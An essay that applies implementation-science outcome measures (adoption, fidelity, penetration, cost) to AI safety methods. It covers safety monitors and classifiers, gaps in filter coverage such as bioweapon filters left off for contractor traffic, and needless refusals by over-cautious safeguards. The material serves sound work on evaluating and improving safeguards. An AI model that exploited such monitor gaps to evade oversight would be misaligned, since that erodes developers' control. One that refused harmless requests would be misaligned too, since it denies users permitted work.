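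Infer's nightly list of bugs failed as a product for developers. The analysis that produced the list did not fail, because developers acted on its results when they received them in a different way. One could object that a tool whose reports everyone ignores is a bad tool, and that calling this an implementation failure just excuses its designers. That objection is right about the list but not about the analysis.

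The distinction determined what the team should fix. The team had already worked hard to reduce false alarms. If it had blamed the analysis for the lack of response, it might have spent months reducing them further, even though the existing rate was low enough for developers to act on most reports.

The National Academies' workshop summary compares an intervention to a serum and its implementation to a syringe, and observes that more research on the serum won't produce a better syringe. This is a fair warning against trying to solve every problem by refining the treatment. But the comparison leaves out that redesigning the method is sometimes the best way to increase its use, as when a serum is changed so that patients can swallow it.

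The objection is strongest when nobody can find an affordable way to get people to use a method. Calling the result an implementation failure may be correct by definition, but it doesn't help much because no better implementation is available. Treatments that work only when delivered almost perfectly raise the same problem.

Suppose one method prevents 10 bad events per 100 people who receive it in full, but only 18% of eligible people do, even with the best support a health authority can afford. Another method prevents 4 per 100 and reaches 80%. The authority should choose the second for now, because it prevents 3.2 bad events per 100 eligible people and the first prevents 1.8. But the first may still be worth improving, because it would prevent more than the second if a redesign raised full use above 32%.

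Evaluators should therefore report both the effect of offering a method and the effect among people who use it. A health authority that can't increase uptake needs the first figure to choose between methods. A patient willing to complete the whole treatment, or a developer deciding whether to redesign a method that few people use, will be more interested in the second.

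## What research since 2011 shows about the taxonomy

The 2011 paper called for researchers to define and measure the eight outcomes more consistently. It also called for research on how strategies change the outcomes, how the outcomes affect one another, and whether they lead to better services and healthier clients. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of this work had been done by October 2020.

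The reviewers looked for papers that cite the 2011 article, mostly through Web of Science. They screened 1,346 abstracts, read 479 papers in full, and kept 400 that reported original data on at least one of the eight outcomes. The search missed studies that used RE-AIM or another framework and did not cite the article, so the results describe research by people who use the taxonomy. More than half of the papers came from the United States.

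| Outcome | Papers that examined it | Share of all 400 | Of these, treated it as a result to explain | Of these, related outcomes to client outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 210 | 52.5% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Fidelity | 157 | 39.3% | 29.3% | 10.2% |
| Feasibility | 154 | 38.5% | 11.7% | 2.6% |
| Adoption | 106 | 26.5% | 19.8% | 1.9% |
| Appropriateness | 87 | 21.8% | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Penetration | 64 | 16.0% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
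| Sustainability | 63 | 15.8% | 22.2% | 1.6% |
| Implementation cost | 31 | 7.8% | 12.9% | 0% |

The third column shows shares calculated from the counts. The review's text gives slightly lower shares, such as 24.0% for adoption and 7.5% for cost, but the outcomes rank in the same order.

The average paper examined about two outcomes. Researchers most often studied whether people liked an intervention. They much less often studied what share of eligible people received it or what implementing it cost, the two things a funder would most want to know. Only 44% of the papers on sustainability covered the phase when organisations are supposed to be sustaining the practice. Many of the others can only have measured early use or the prospects for continued use.

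### Few tests of causes or effects

Implementation outcomes are supposed to be effects of deliberate efforts, but only 56 of the 400 papers (14%) examined how an implementation strategy related to an outcome, and 24 of those were experiments. Most papers reported only the level of an outcome. A clinic can learn from such a paper that therapists elsewhere found a treatment acceptable, but not what would make its own therapists accept it.

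Only 21 papers tested whether implementation outcomes were related to one another. Three compared acceptability with adoption, but none compared it with penetration or sustainability, although according to the 2011 paper, acceptability should affect all three outcomes. No paper examined whether cost was related to any other implementation outcome.

The review gives conflicting counts of the papers that related implementation outcomes to service outcomes. Its text gives 23 (5.8%), one table gives 22, and another gives 4.8%, which would be 19. Proctor and colleagues later published corrections to the article, but did not change these figures. All three counts are about one paper in twenty. None of these papers examined safety or equity, two of the six service outcomes in the 2011 model. Another 22 papers (5.5%) related implementation outcomes, most often fidelity, to client outcomes.

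### Is good implementation a precondition of benefit?

In the 2011 model, clients benefit only if a method is implemented well. People who use the model commonly assume this but seldom test it. Proctor and colleagues themselves conclude that the field has not yet shown empirically that its work improves health.

Some implementation outcomes are clearly preconditions for benefit. Without any penetration, for example, no clients receive the therapy, so it can't help them. This is much less obvious for acceptability, cost and sustainability. Staff may deliver a treatment they dislike because their employer requires it, and it may still work. A clinic may overspend on training, or drop a therapy after a year, without undoing the good it did for clients in that year. These three outcomes probably affect how many people benefit and for how long, but that is a weaker claim than calling them preconditions,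 and it may well be true of some methods and not others.

Research from outside the sample fills part of the gap, but its findings conflict on how fidelity relates to clients' results and on whether staff ratings predict use. Penetration has been studied less. One hypothesis in the 2011 paper was that wider penetration brings more benefit, but only about five papers in the sample examined penetration and also related implementation to client outcomes.

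Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning some clinics to receive coaching, then measuring both penetration and clients' health at all of them. If coaching raised penetration by 20 percentage points but clients as a group were no healthier than those at the other clinics, wider use of the therapy would have had little benefit there.

Researchers disagree about whether every trial of an implementation strategy needs to measure effects on clients. Proctor and colleagues want more studies that do, but they also defend trials that stop at an implementation outcome, because these can show which strategies work. Stopping there seems reasonable when good evidence shows that the intervention helps people in similar settings. Without such evidence, a successful trial might only show how to spread a practice that doesn't help anyone.

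### Where instruments are plentiful and where they are scarce

Researchers may also study acceptability so often because they have many ways to measure it. *Outcomes for implementation science*, the 2015 review by Cara Lewis and colleagues, covers instruments for mental and behavioural health. Researchers updated it in 2020, finding 150 measures and rating 102. Khadjesari and colleagues published their review of physical health care the same year.

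| Outcome | Mental health, 2015 | Mental health, 2020 | Physical health, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 50 | 32 | 33 |
| Adoption | 19 | 26 | 4 |
| Appropriateness | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Implementation cost | 8 | 31 | 0 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| Fidelity | 0 | 18 | Not covered |
| Penetration | 4 | 23 | 4 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| All instruments | 104 | 150 | 55 |

The two mental health columns are a poor guide to trends. The count of acceptability questionnaires fell by eighteen in five years, but existing questionnaires don't disappear, so the reviewers must have selected or classified them differently. The 2020 figures also add up to 168, which means some measures count towards more than one outcome. The 2015 count for fidelity is zero because the reviewers included only instruments that would work for any intervention, and most fidelity scales, like the one for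 supported employment, are specific to a single method.

Lewis and colleagues rated each instrument from 0 (no evidence) to 4 on six properties. The median total was 8 out of 24. They found no information on reliability for 51% of the instruments, on whether scores predict anything for 82%, or on whether scores detect change for 96%. None of the eight feasibility instruments had evidence that its scores predict anything. The 2020 update found more information, but it was still often missing for many properties.

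The results for physical health care were similar. Khadjesari and colleagues graded 35 of 62 scales "poor" for reliability and 36 of 63 "poor" for validity. Their grading is strict, but some gaps would be clear under any grading rule. Researchers had checked whether scores were stable over time for only five of the 65 scales, and whether they could detect change for only two.

Both the ratings of instruments and the categories they are placed in remain unsettled, as the Levels of Institutionalization Scales show. These scales measure how far a health programme has become part of an organisation. Lewis and colleagues classed them under penetration and gave them the highest total in their review, 19.5 out of 24. Khadjesari and colleagues classed a version of them under sustainability, graded it "poor" for both reliability and validity, and scored it 4 out of 22 on their second checklist. The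 two reviews used different checklists and evidence from different settings, so the ratings don't strictly contradict each other. But a researcher using the reviews to choose an instrument would reach opposite conclusions about the scales.

Many instruments have had little testing because researchers wrote them for a single project. In the 2015 review, database searches found only 14% of the instruments, and most of the rest came from contacting researchers and searching newsletters. Some researchers declined to share their instruments because they did not think they were good enough. If every study of acceptability uses its own questions, nobody can tell whether a difference between two studies comes from the treatments or from the wording of the questions.

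A shortage of questionnaires matters less for cost and penetration, because researchers can calculate both from records. The Society for Implementation Research Collaboration (SIRC), which runs a repository of instruments, left cost measures out of its ratings. SIRC's *Cost Measures* (2019) explains that they are not self-report questionnaires with several items, so the usual tests don't apply. *Reflections on the measurement of implementation constructs* (Wensing, 2021) points out that many outcomes describe a team or organisation, while standard validation methods were designed for questionnaires about individuals. Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for a clinic's penetration rate, for example, but researchers can check the rate by auditing a sample of client records.

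The shortage of instruments is more serious for appropriateness and sustainability. Appropriateness is a perception, so researchers have to ask people about it, and each review found only six or seven instruments for doing so. For sustainability, records can show whether an organisation has used a method, but not whether it is likely to continue.

### Modes and attributes

In *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes*, Balayah, Stavropoulou and colleagues (2025) propose a larger change. They compared the definitions of 55 outcome labels from 53 publications and sorted them into two groups. Three "modes" describe where an organisation is in the process of implementation, and five "attributes" describe how thorough that process is.

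| Part of the framework | What it covers | 2011 outcomes placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement (mode) | Readiness, opinions of an innovation, and decisions to adopt or reject it | Acceptability, adoption, appropriateness, feasibility |
| Active implementation (mode) | Putting the innovation into use, how faithfully and at what cost | Fidelity, implementation cost |
| Integration (mode) | Making the innovation part of normal structures and routines, and keeping it there | Sustainability |
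| Depth (attribute) | How thoroughly an organisation uses it | Penetration |
| Breadth (attribute) | How far it spreads across organisations and populations | None |
| Pace (attribute) | How quickly implementation progresses | None |
| Adaptation (attribute) | How far people adjust it to needs and circumstances | None |
| De-implementation (attribute) | How far people abandon or replace an older practice | None |

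The framework puts the outcomes in a rough order and separates thorough use within one organisation from spread to others. It also has names for failure at each stage, such as when people never seriously consider an innovation, or use it for a while before performance slips back.

But this grouping blurs a more important distinction, between a therapist's opinion of a treatment and her first use of it. Engagement includes both, so "high engagement" could describe a clinic where everyone likes the treatment and nobody has tried it. Depth and breadth are also hard to separate, because Balayah and colleagues place penetration under depth and reach under breadth, although researchers usually calculate the two in almost the same way. The team also relied on its own interpretation of definitions to sort the outcomes. Nobody has yet shown that studies organised this way predict or explain more than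 studies that use the 2011 list.

The review also found that few publications distinguish sustainability from sustainment. Of the 16 that define continued use, 14 call it "sustainability", and only two reserve that word for the likelihood or capacity of continuing. Readers therefore need to check which meaning a study uses.

De-implementation, which means stopping an old practice, is the most useful addition. The 2011 list covers only the new practice, so a clinic could introduce a better test, give it to every patient and still order the old one each time. Adoption and penetration would look perfect, but patients would have two tests and the clinic would pay for both. Researchers can measure de-implementation with an existing outcome by calculating the penetration of the old practice and counting a fall as success.

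### Other proposed outcomes

In the 2023 review, 32 papers measured outcomes outside the original eight. The most common was usefulness or usability, in 14 papers. The 2011 paper had treated usefulness as another word for appropriateness, and utility as another word for feasibility. Proctor and colleagues now think they may be distinct concepts. This needs testing, because acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility are already hard to separate with existing questionnaires, and a fourth rating could easily overlap with all three.

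Khadjesari and colleagues suggest moving intention to use an intervention from adoption to acceptability or appropriateness. Taking it out of adoption would make adoption less ambiguous. But a therapist can find a treatment acceptable without intending to use it, so it would be better to report intention separately.

Recent papers add other candidate outcomes. *Practical application of hybrid effectiveness–implementation studies for intervention research* lists availability, health equity and scale-up as outcomes already in wide use. *So what?*, a 2025 paper on the impact of implementation science, names speed, scale-up, sustainment, de-implementation and equity as priorities for the field.

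Speed is important, but attaching a date to an existing outcome can capture it. For example, reporting that penetration reached 50% after eight months at one clinic and after three years at another shows both level and pace. Scale-up is harder to use because its meaning varies. Balayah and colleagues found one source that used it to mean spread within an organisation, while others used nearly identical terms to mean reaching more of the population. Reporting the number of adopting sites and the share of eligible people reached would avoid the ambiguity.

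Equity fills a gap in the taxonomy, because any of the taxonomy's measures can be an average that hides large differences between groups. Suppose a therapy reaches 70% of eligible city clients and 30% of eligible rural clients, and the two groups are the same size. Penetration is 50%, the same as if the therapy reached half of each group. Proctor and colleagues propose modelling equitable access as a function of fidelity, penetration and sustainment, but overall levels of these can't show the 40-point difference. They also suggest examining the outcomes separately for subgroups, which would show it.

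*Design and method considerations for equity-centered implementation science and practice*, a 2026 paper, takes this second approach. It treats every outcome as having an overall level and a distribution across groups, and recommends keeping the existing frameworks rather than adopting an equity-specific one. This is the better approach because a separate equity score would not show whether rural clients lacked access to the therapy or received a poorer version of it.

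### Six recommendations for reporting

Most of these additions depend on researchers reporting the existing outcomes in more detail, which they often fail to do. Lengnick-Hall and colleagues encountered this problem while extracting data for the ten-year review, which then contained 358 papers. Even after the team had discussed unclear cases and revised its extraction form, members needed further help with about 8% of the papers.

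Each of their six recommendations addresses a fault they found. The last column has examples from an imaginary trial of coaching for therapists learning a new therapy.

| Recommendation | A fault in published papers | A report that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Define each outcome and use its name consistently | The introduction promised results on fidelity and sustainment, but the results covered only fidelity | "Adoption means that a therapist has delivered at least one session of the therapy." |
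| State the role of each outcome in the analysis | Researchers set out to study adoption, then assessed barriers to it | "The trial tests whether coaching increases adoption. Fidelity figures are descriptive only." |
| Name the referent | The aims concerned an intervention, but the discussion concerned the intervention combined with a strategy | "Fidelity refers to therapists' delivery of the therapy, not to the coaching." |
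| Give the source and type of data | Fidelity came from "project records", with no further detail | "Two trained raters scored recorded sessions on a 20-item checklist." |
| Give the number and timing of measurements | Readers could not tell whether assessments in one quarter followed the same providers over time | "Raters scored one session per therapist at 3, 6 and 12 months after training." |
| Distinguish the unit observed from the unit analysed | Researchers judged a group's sustainability from individual interviews without explaining how | "Raters scored sessions. The analysis compares clinic averages, because whole clinics were randomly assigned to coaching." |

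As part of the last recommendation, Lengnick-Hall and colleagues ask researchers to justify combining individual answers into a score for a team or organisation, and to test whether its members agree. If five therapists rate a treatment 5 for appropriateness and five rate it 1, the average is 3, even though the clinic has no shared opinion.

They also object to merging outcomes without justification. One paper combined acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility into a single variable called "value", so readers can't tell which of the three caused a low score.

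Following all six recommendations would make studies much easier to compare, but it wouldn't make their data accurate. A paper can state precisely that therapists reported their own use every week, but the therapists may still have overstated it. The recommendations also don't single out the denominator, so researchers who report penetration should say who counts as eligible to receive the intervention, or as expected to deliver it.

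## The eight outcomes defined for AI safety methods

Proctor and colleagues defined the eight outcomes mainly for treatments and services that one person provides to another. An AI safety method might instead be a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a way of training a model, or a test that a developer runs before release. Before applying the outcomes to such methods, researchers have to decide who delivers the method, who or what receives it, and what to count.

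The closest precedent is *Measuring the Implementation of Behavioral Intervention Technologies* (Hermes, Lyon and colleagues, 2019), which redefined all eight outcomes for websites, apps and sensors that help people with conditions such as depression or insomnia. Much of its advice also suits AI. Some programs reach users without a provider, so researchers should measure adoption and fidelity among users too. Software also changes with every update, so the paper recommends tracking when each change happened and what it altered.

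Other work applies parts of the taxonomy to AI products. *What is Implementation Science* (2025) discusses adoption, fidelity, penetration and sustainability for AI tools in medical imaging. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* recommends checking appropriateness, feasibility, fidelity and sustainability before a trial of, say, an AI tutor, so that evaluators don't mistake poor delivery for a failure of the AI. In both cases the AI is the intervention, whereas a safety method is an intervention meant to make the AI safer.

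Research on "responsible AI" tools, such as software that tests models for unfair bias, is closer in subject but uses different concepts. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools. Most evaluations tested whether people could use a tool, and few tested whether it changed how they developed AI. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) distinguishes between knowing about a risk management framework, adopting it and getting value from it.

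No published work appears to apply all eight outcomes to AI safety methods, so the definitions below are a new, untested application of the taxonomy.

### Who delivers what to whom

| Type of method | Who delivers it | Setting | How it could prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training technique, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Engineers who train the model | A training run | The model behaves differently for everyone who uses it later |
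| Evaluation, such as a test for dangerous abilities | The developer's test team or an outside evaluator | A decision about release | Managers delay the release or add protections |
| Monitor, such as a filter that checks each request | Engineers who run the product | A product in use | The filter blocks individual requests |

In a clinic, the person who receives a treatment is usually the person it is meant to help. With AI safety methods, the recipient is a model or a request, and the people who benefit may never have used the product. For example, a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks protects the companies that criminals would have attacked. Penetration is therefore a count of models or requests, while effectiveness depends on how the method affects harm to people.

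Implementation strategies are efforts to get developers to use a method, such as publishing its code, lending them engineers or passing a law. These strategies need separate figures.

The three types of method also depend on people to different degrees. Once engineers install a filter, it can block requests without further decisions, but an evaluation prevents nothing unless someone acts on the result. A developer could run a test exactly as designed, find a dangerous ability and release the model anyway. Researchers studying an evaluation should therefore also record which decisions it changed.

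### Why a benchmark score is not effectiveness

The effectiveness of a safety method is how much harm it prevents in ordinary use. Berman and colleagues distinguish this from efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions. A benchmark score is evidence of efficacy, because the researchers choose the test requests and settings and make sure the method is switched on. The nearest medical equivalent is a laboratory trial.

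The protection may be smaller in a real product for several reasons. One is that benchmarks give a monitor credit for catching requests that the model would have refused anyway (Karne, 2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*). Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 900 of them. If a monitor catches 855 of those 900 and 45 of the other 100, its score is 90%, but it stops fewer than half of the requests the model would have answered.

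Real requests can also differ from the test set. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case for signs that a user wants help with a cyberattack. They found that existing types of probe trained on short prompts did not work reliably on long ones.

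People who build benchmarks also doubt how much the scores mean. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities and companies. The interviewees were unsure whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. Those working in industry evaluated their own products with other methods, including user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Five people recruited mostly through professional contacts can't represent the field, but their accounts fit the view that a benchmark is an early test.

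A developer could measure effectiveness by switching a monitor on for a randomly chosen half of its users. The share of harmful requests the product answers would be a service outcome, and any harm people suffer would be a client outcome. Developers can estimate the service outcome by checking a sample of conversations. The client outcome is much harder to estimate, because serious harm is rare and may happen where the developer can't see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a lack of evidence on how far developers can reduce emerging risks in real-world conditions.

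### Definitions, units and data sources

In this table, the "published configuration" means the version and settings that the method's authors tested and described.

| Outcome | Meaning for a safety method | Unit | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | How agreeable the method is to the people who would install, run or use it | Average rating from 1 to 5, separately for engineers, managers and users | Questionnaires such as the AIM; interviews |
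| Adoption | A developer's decision to use the method, or its first real use, reported separately | Number of developers, with names and dates | Public announcements; deployment records |
| Appropriateness | How well staff think the method fits the threat and the product | Separate ratings for the threat and the product | Questionnaires such as the IAM; interviews |
| Feasibility | Whether a developer can run the method with its existing staff and systems | Share of attempted installations that work; weeks taken | Project records; pilot tests |
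| Fidelity | How closely the deployed configuration matches the published one | Share of essential settings that match on a given date, with each mismatch listed | Configuration files; change logs; outside audits |
| Implementation cost | What it costs to put the method into use, reported beside what it costs to run | Staff hours to install; extra computing power, delay and lost capability to run | Time records; computing bills; sampled traffic |
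| Penetration | How much of what the method should cover it actually covers | Share of developers, models or requests | Lists of models and products; traffic logs |
| Sustainability | Whether the developer keeps using the method as models change | Share of later model versions that still have it; days switched off | Version histories; monitoring records |

Most of the data sources in the last column belong to the developers. An outside researcher can often find out what a company has announced but not which settings it uses. For fidelity and penetration in particular, a report should state whether the figure comes only from the developer or an outsider has checked it.

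### Choosing a denominator

Penetration can differ greatly depending on the unit. Suppose a developer offers ten models and puts a monitor on the two most popular, which handle 90% of its requests. Penetration is 20% by model and 90% by request. The request figure is more useful for a harm that could arise in any conversation. But if the danger comes mainly from a few determined attackers, they can move to a model without the monitor, so covering 90% of requests might prevent far less than 90% of the harm that full coverage would prevent.

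Whether coverage is complete depends on which requests count as eligible. The AI company Anthropic runs automated safety checks on every user request to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so penetration for those models is 100%. But in June 2026 Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Penetration falls below 100% if researchers count Mythos 5 requests as eligible, but not if they exclude them because Anthropic chose these users for defensive work. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the researchers made.

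Some methods have parts that should process only a fraction of the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe that takes little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. During a month of testing on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. A researcher who looked only at the larger classifier would report a penetration of about 5.5%, although the system covered every exchange.

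Researchers also need to distinguish rates per session from rates per request. Anthropic estimated at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. If sessions averaged 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a single request that triggered the safeguards, the safeguards would trigger on only 0.25% of requests.

There may be no usable count of requests for models that anyone can download. Hermes and colleagues describe the same problem with health programs open to anyone online, and suggest estimating the denominator from how common the condition is. The equivalent for AI would be to survey organisations that run downloaded models about which safety methods they have installed.

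### Where the definitions fit badly

Fidelity in therapy partly measures differences between one session and the next. Software with the same settings is much more consistent, so it makes little sense to compare how well a filter followed its instructions from one day to the next. But developers can use different versions of the filter, set different thresholds for blocking a request and check different parts of a conversation. Fidelity in the usual sense still matters where people do part of the work, for instance when staff have to review a monitor's warnings within an hour.

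A fidelity figure also needs a date, because a method and its documentation can both change. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed one of its safeguards so that it passes requests to another model, and updated the documentation to match. Comparing the new safeguard with the old document would show a mismatch, even though Anthropic had documented the change.

High fidelity isn't always good. Cunningham and colleagues observe that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked. A developer that kept the published configuration unchanged for two years could score 100% for both fidelity and sustainment while the protection weakened. A better assessment would compare the deployed version with the latest one that the method's authors recommend, and repeat the effectiveness test after major changes.

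If only five companies train the most capable models, each one changes the adoption rate by 20 percentage points regardless of its size, so a list of companies and dates is more informative than a percentage. Staff ratings can also be unreliable in such small groups. If four engineers run a monitor, they may doubt that their answers are anonymous and avoid criticising a method that their employer has publicly endorsed.

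Finally, a developer may use a method under another name. Kramár and colleagues tested an arrangement much like Anthropic's, in which a probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. Someone who searched Google's documents for "Constitutional Classifiers" could easily miss this arrangement. But the similarity doesn't show that either company copied the other, since engineers have for decades combined classifiers that need little compute with ones that need more. Before they start counting, researchers should list the components that define a method and decide whether to measure how widely developers use that kind of method or how much influence a particular paper had.

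Training techniques are even harder to trace. An auditor can look for a filter because it is a separate piece of software, but a technique that engineers have merged into a long training process may be visible only in the training records.

### What safety methods cost to run

Installing a method takes engineers' time only at the start, but the method can use computing power, add delay and reduce capability for as long as it runs. Some recent papers report these ongoing effects alongside their safety results.

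*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues then compared that design with three newer ones they built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

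| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Requests refused in real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| Classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

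The final system uses just 3.5% as much computing power as the earlier design, a very large saving. If the earlier design still added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, the final system would add about 0.8%. That is a rough estimate, because the classifiers and the models they protect have changed since 2025.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which would be a fall of 87%. But the 0.38% is an increase in refusals in a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of requests that the system flagged. Their figure of 0.073% for the earlier design is a closer comparison and implies a fall of about a third. Two of the designs they rejected refused fewer requests than the final system.

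The safety results are also based on small counts. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier design, but only two, five and one in the newer ones, so the differences among the newer designs could easily be due to chance.

These refusal rates include requests that the system was right to block. To find the rate of needless refusals, someone has to read a sample of the blocked requests and judge how many were harmless.

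*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) shows that a safety score can mislead readers who don't also see how often a method refuses harmless requests. As a baseline, the paper tests a crude method that starts each reply with the opening words of a refusal and then lets the model continue. This method scored 99.0% on a benchmark of harmful requests, but it also raised refusals on a separate set of harmless requests from 10.0% to 29.0%. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studies requests from people defending computer systems, recommends that safety evaluations also measure needless refusals and their effect on users' work.

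Delay matters because users may have to wait for the check. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier took 57 milliseconds per check, compared with 792 for an earlier one. It was also slightly more accurate, scoring 82.8 compared with 81.0 on a measure that balances missed harmful requests against false alarms.

A method can be cheap to run but expensive to prepare. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as language models used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the running cost. But training probes on long conversations, to make them more reliable on such inputs, cost more than ten times as much as training on short ones. Installation can also be expensive. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), safety tools for openly available models often don't work together, which adds to development time and cost.

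Lost capability is the hardest cost to summarise because it can fall mainly on a few users. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, this applied to most requests about biology and chemistry. On average, less than 5% of sessions were affected, but a biologist would often get the weaker model and a novelist hardly ever would.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, gives results for Fable 5 on a test called Agents' Last Exam. The model passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If the diverted tasks were as hard as the rest, the safeguards lowered the overall result by 0.8 percentage points. But they may have been harder or easier,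 since the safeguards select tasks by subject. According to the article, a score taken without the safeguards would describe a version of the model that the public can't use.

### A complete report for an invented method

Latch is a hypothetical monitor for AI coding agents, which are models that write and run code on a user's computer. It checks each command before the agent runs it and blocks any that would destroy files the user did not ask the agent to change. An incident is a session in which a user loses such files.

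Latch's code is public, and five invented developers, A to E, were offered engineering help. Together they handle 100 million sessions a month: A handles 50 million, B 20 million, C 15 million, D 10 million and E 5 million. All the numbers below are invented too.

| Measure | Result after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Latch blocks 95% of the destructive commands in a test set |
| Acceptability | Engineers 4.1 out of 5 (30 people); product managers 2.6 (10 people) |
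| Appropriateness | Engineers rate Latch 4.4 for the threat and 3.1 for their product |
| Feasibility | Three of four attempted installations worked, typically after six weeks |
| Adoption | A, B, D and E announced that they would use Latch; A, D and E run it |
| Fidelity | D and E match all six essential settings; A matches five, but has raised the threshold so that Latch blocks only the most obvious cases |
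| Implementation cost | 2,400 engineer-hours, including 600 at B, which gave up |
| Running cost | 2% more computing power and 40 milliseconds per command; Latch needlessly blocks 0.8% of harmless commands at the published threshold and 0.1% at A's |
| Penetration | 40 million sessions a month: 28 million at A, 8 million at D and 4 million at E |
| Sustainment | A, D and E still run Latch; E switched it off for three weeks while changing models |
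| Effectiveness | In randomised tests before the full launch, incidents per million sessions fell from 50 to 20 at D and from 50 to 45 at A |

Suppose that every developer had 50 incidents per million sessions before Latch, or 5,000 a month in total, and that Latch works as well at E as at D. At D and E, it prevents 30 incidents per million sessions across 12 million monthly sessions, or 360 a month. At A, it prevents 5 per million across 28 million, or 140 a month. Latch therefore prevents 500 incidents a month, 10% of the total, although it scored 95% on the benchmark and three of the five developers run it.

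Poor use explains only part of the gap. In D's randomised test, Latch used the published settings and cut incidents by 60%. If all five developers ran it that way in every session, incidents would probably fall by about 60%, not 95%. The benchmark may contain commands that are easier to recognise than the ones agents run.

The rest of the gap, from 60% to 10%, comes from missing coverage and from A's threshold. The average fidelity score would hide the threshold problem, because the three developers together match 94% of the essential settings, but A's one mismatch affects 70% of the sessions in which Latch runs.

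| Change | Extra incidents prevented each month |
|---|---|
| A extends Latch to its other 22 million sessions at its current threshold | 110 |
| A restores the published threshold in the 28 million sessions already covered | 700 |
| B and C run Latch in all their sessions at the published threshold | 1,050 |

The last change would prevent the most incidents, but B has already spent 600 hours on an installation that failed and C has not tried. A could restore its threshold without installing anything.

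Latch's authors should first find out why A changed the threshold. The reason may be needless blocks. If a session has 50 harmless commands and Latch's mistakes are independent, needless blocks at a rate of 0.8% would interrupt about 33% of sessions (1 − 0.992⁵⁰), compared with about 5% at A's threshold. These interruptions would also explain why product managers rate Latch so much lower than engineers do.

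A's unusual setting counts as poor fidelity, but a weakness in Latch probably caused it. If A is pressed to restore the threshold, it might switch Latch off altogether. The authors would do better to reduce needless blocks at the published threshold to about 0.1%, provided that Latch still stops as many destructive commands, and then ask A to test it again.

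## Should AI safety research report use alongside benchmark results?

No real safety method appears to have a public record as complete as the one invented for Latch. Researchers who study AI developers have mostly counted what the developers disclose. The best evidence about use comes from a few incidents, most of which the developers themselves described.

### What the transparency studies measure

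*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main AI models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. The drop doesn't necessarily mean companies became more secretive. According to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), the team had made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of those four, xAI and Midjourney, came last.

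A transparency score is not one of the eight outcomes. Suppose one developer runs a monitor on every request but doesn't disclose it, while another publishes a detailed description of a monitor that covers only one minor product. The second would score higher for transparency, although the first has far higher penetration.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring adoption. It covers 30 AI agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. Only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A published evaluation is some evidence that a developer tests its agent. But developers may have tested some of the other 26 privately, so the adoption rate could be higher than four in 30.

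Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what developers publish after release, including whether they share usage information and report incidents. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports relating to 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). This is again a study of disclosure, but usage figures would give outsiders the denominator they need to calculate penetration. For example, 40 million monitored sessions a month would be about 98% of a total of 41 million, but only 10% of 400 million.

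### Filters that did not cover contractors

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show how far adoption and penetration can differ. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, so a survey of developers would have counted it as an adopter from then on. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

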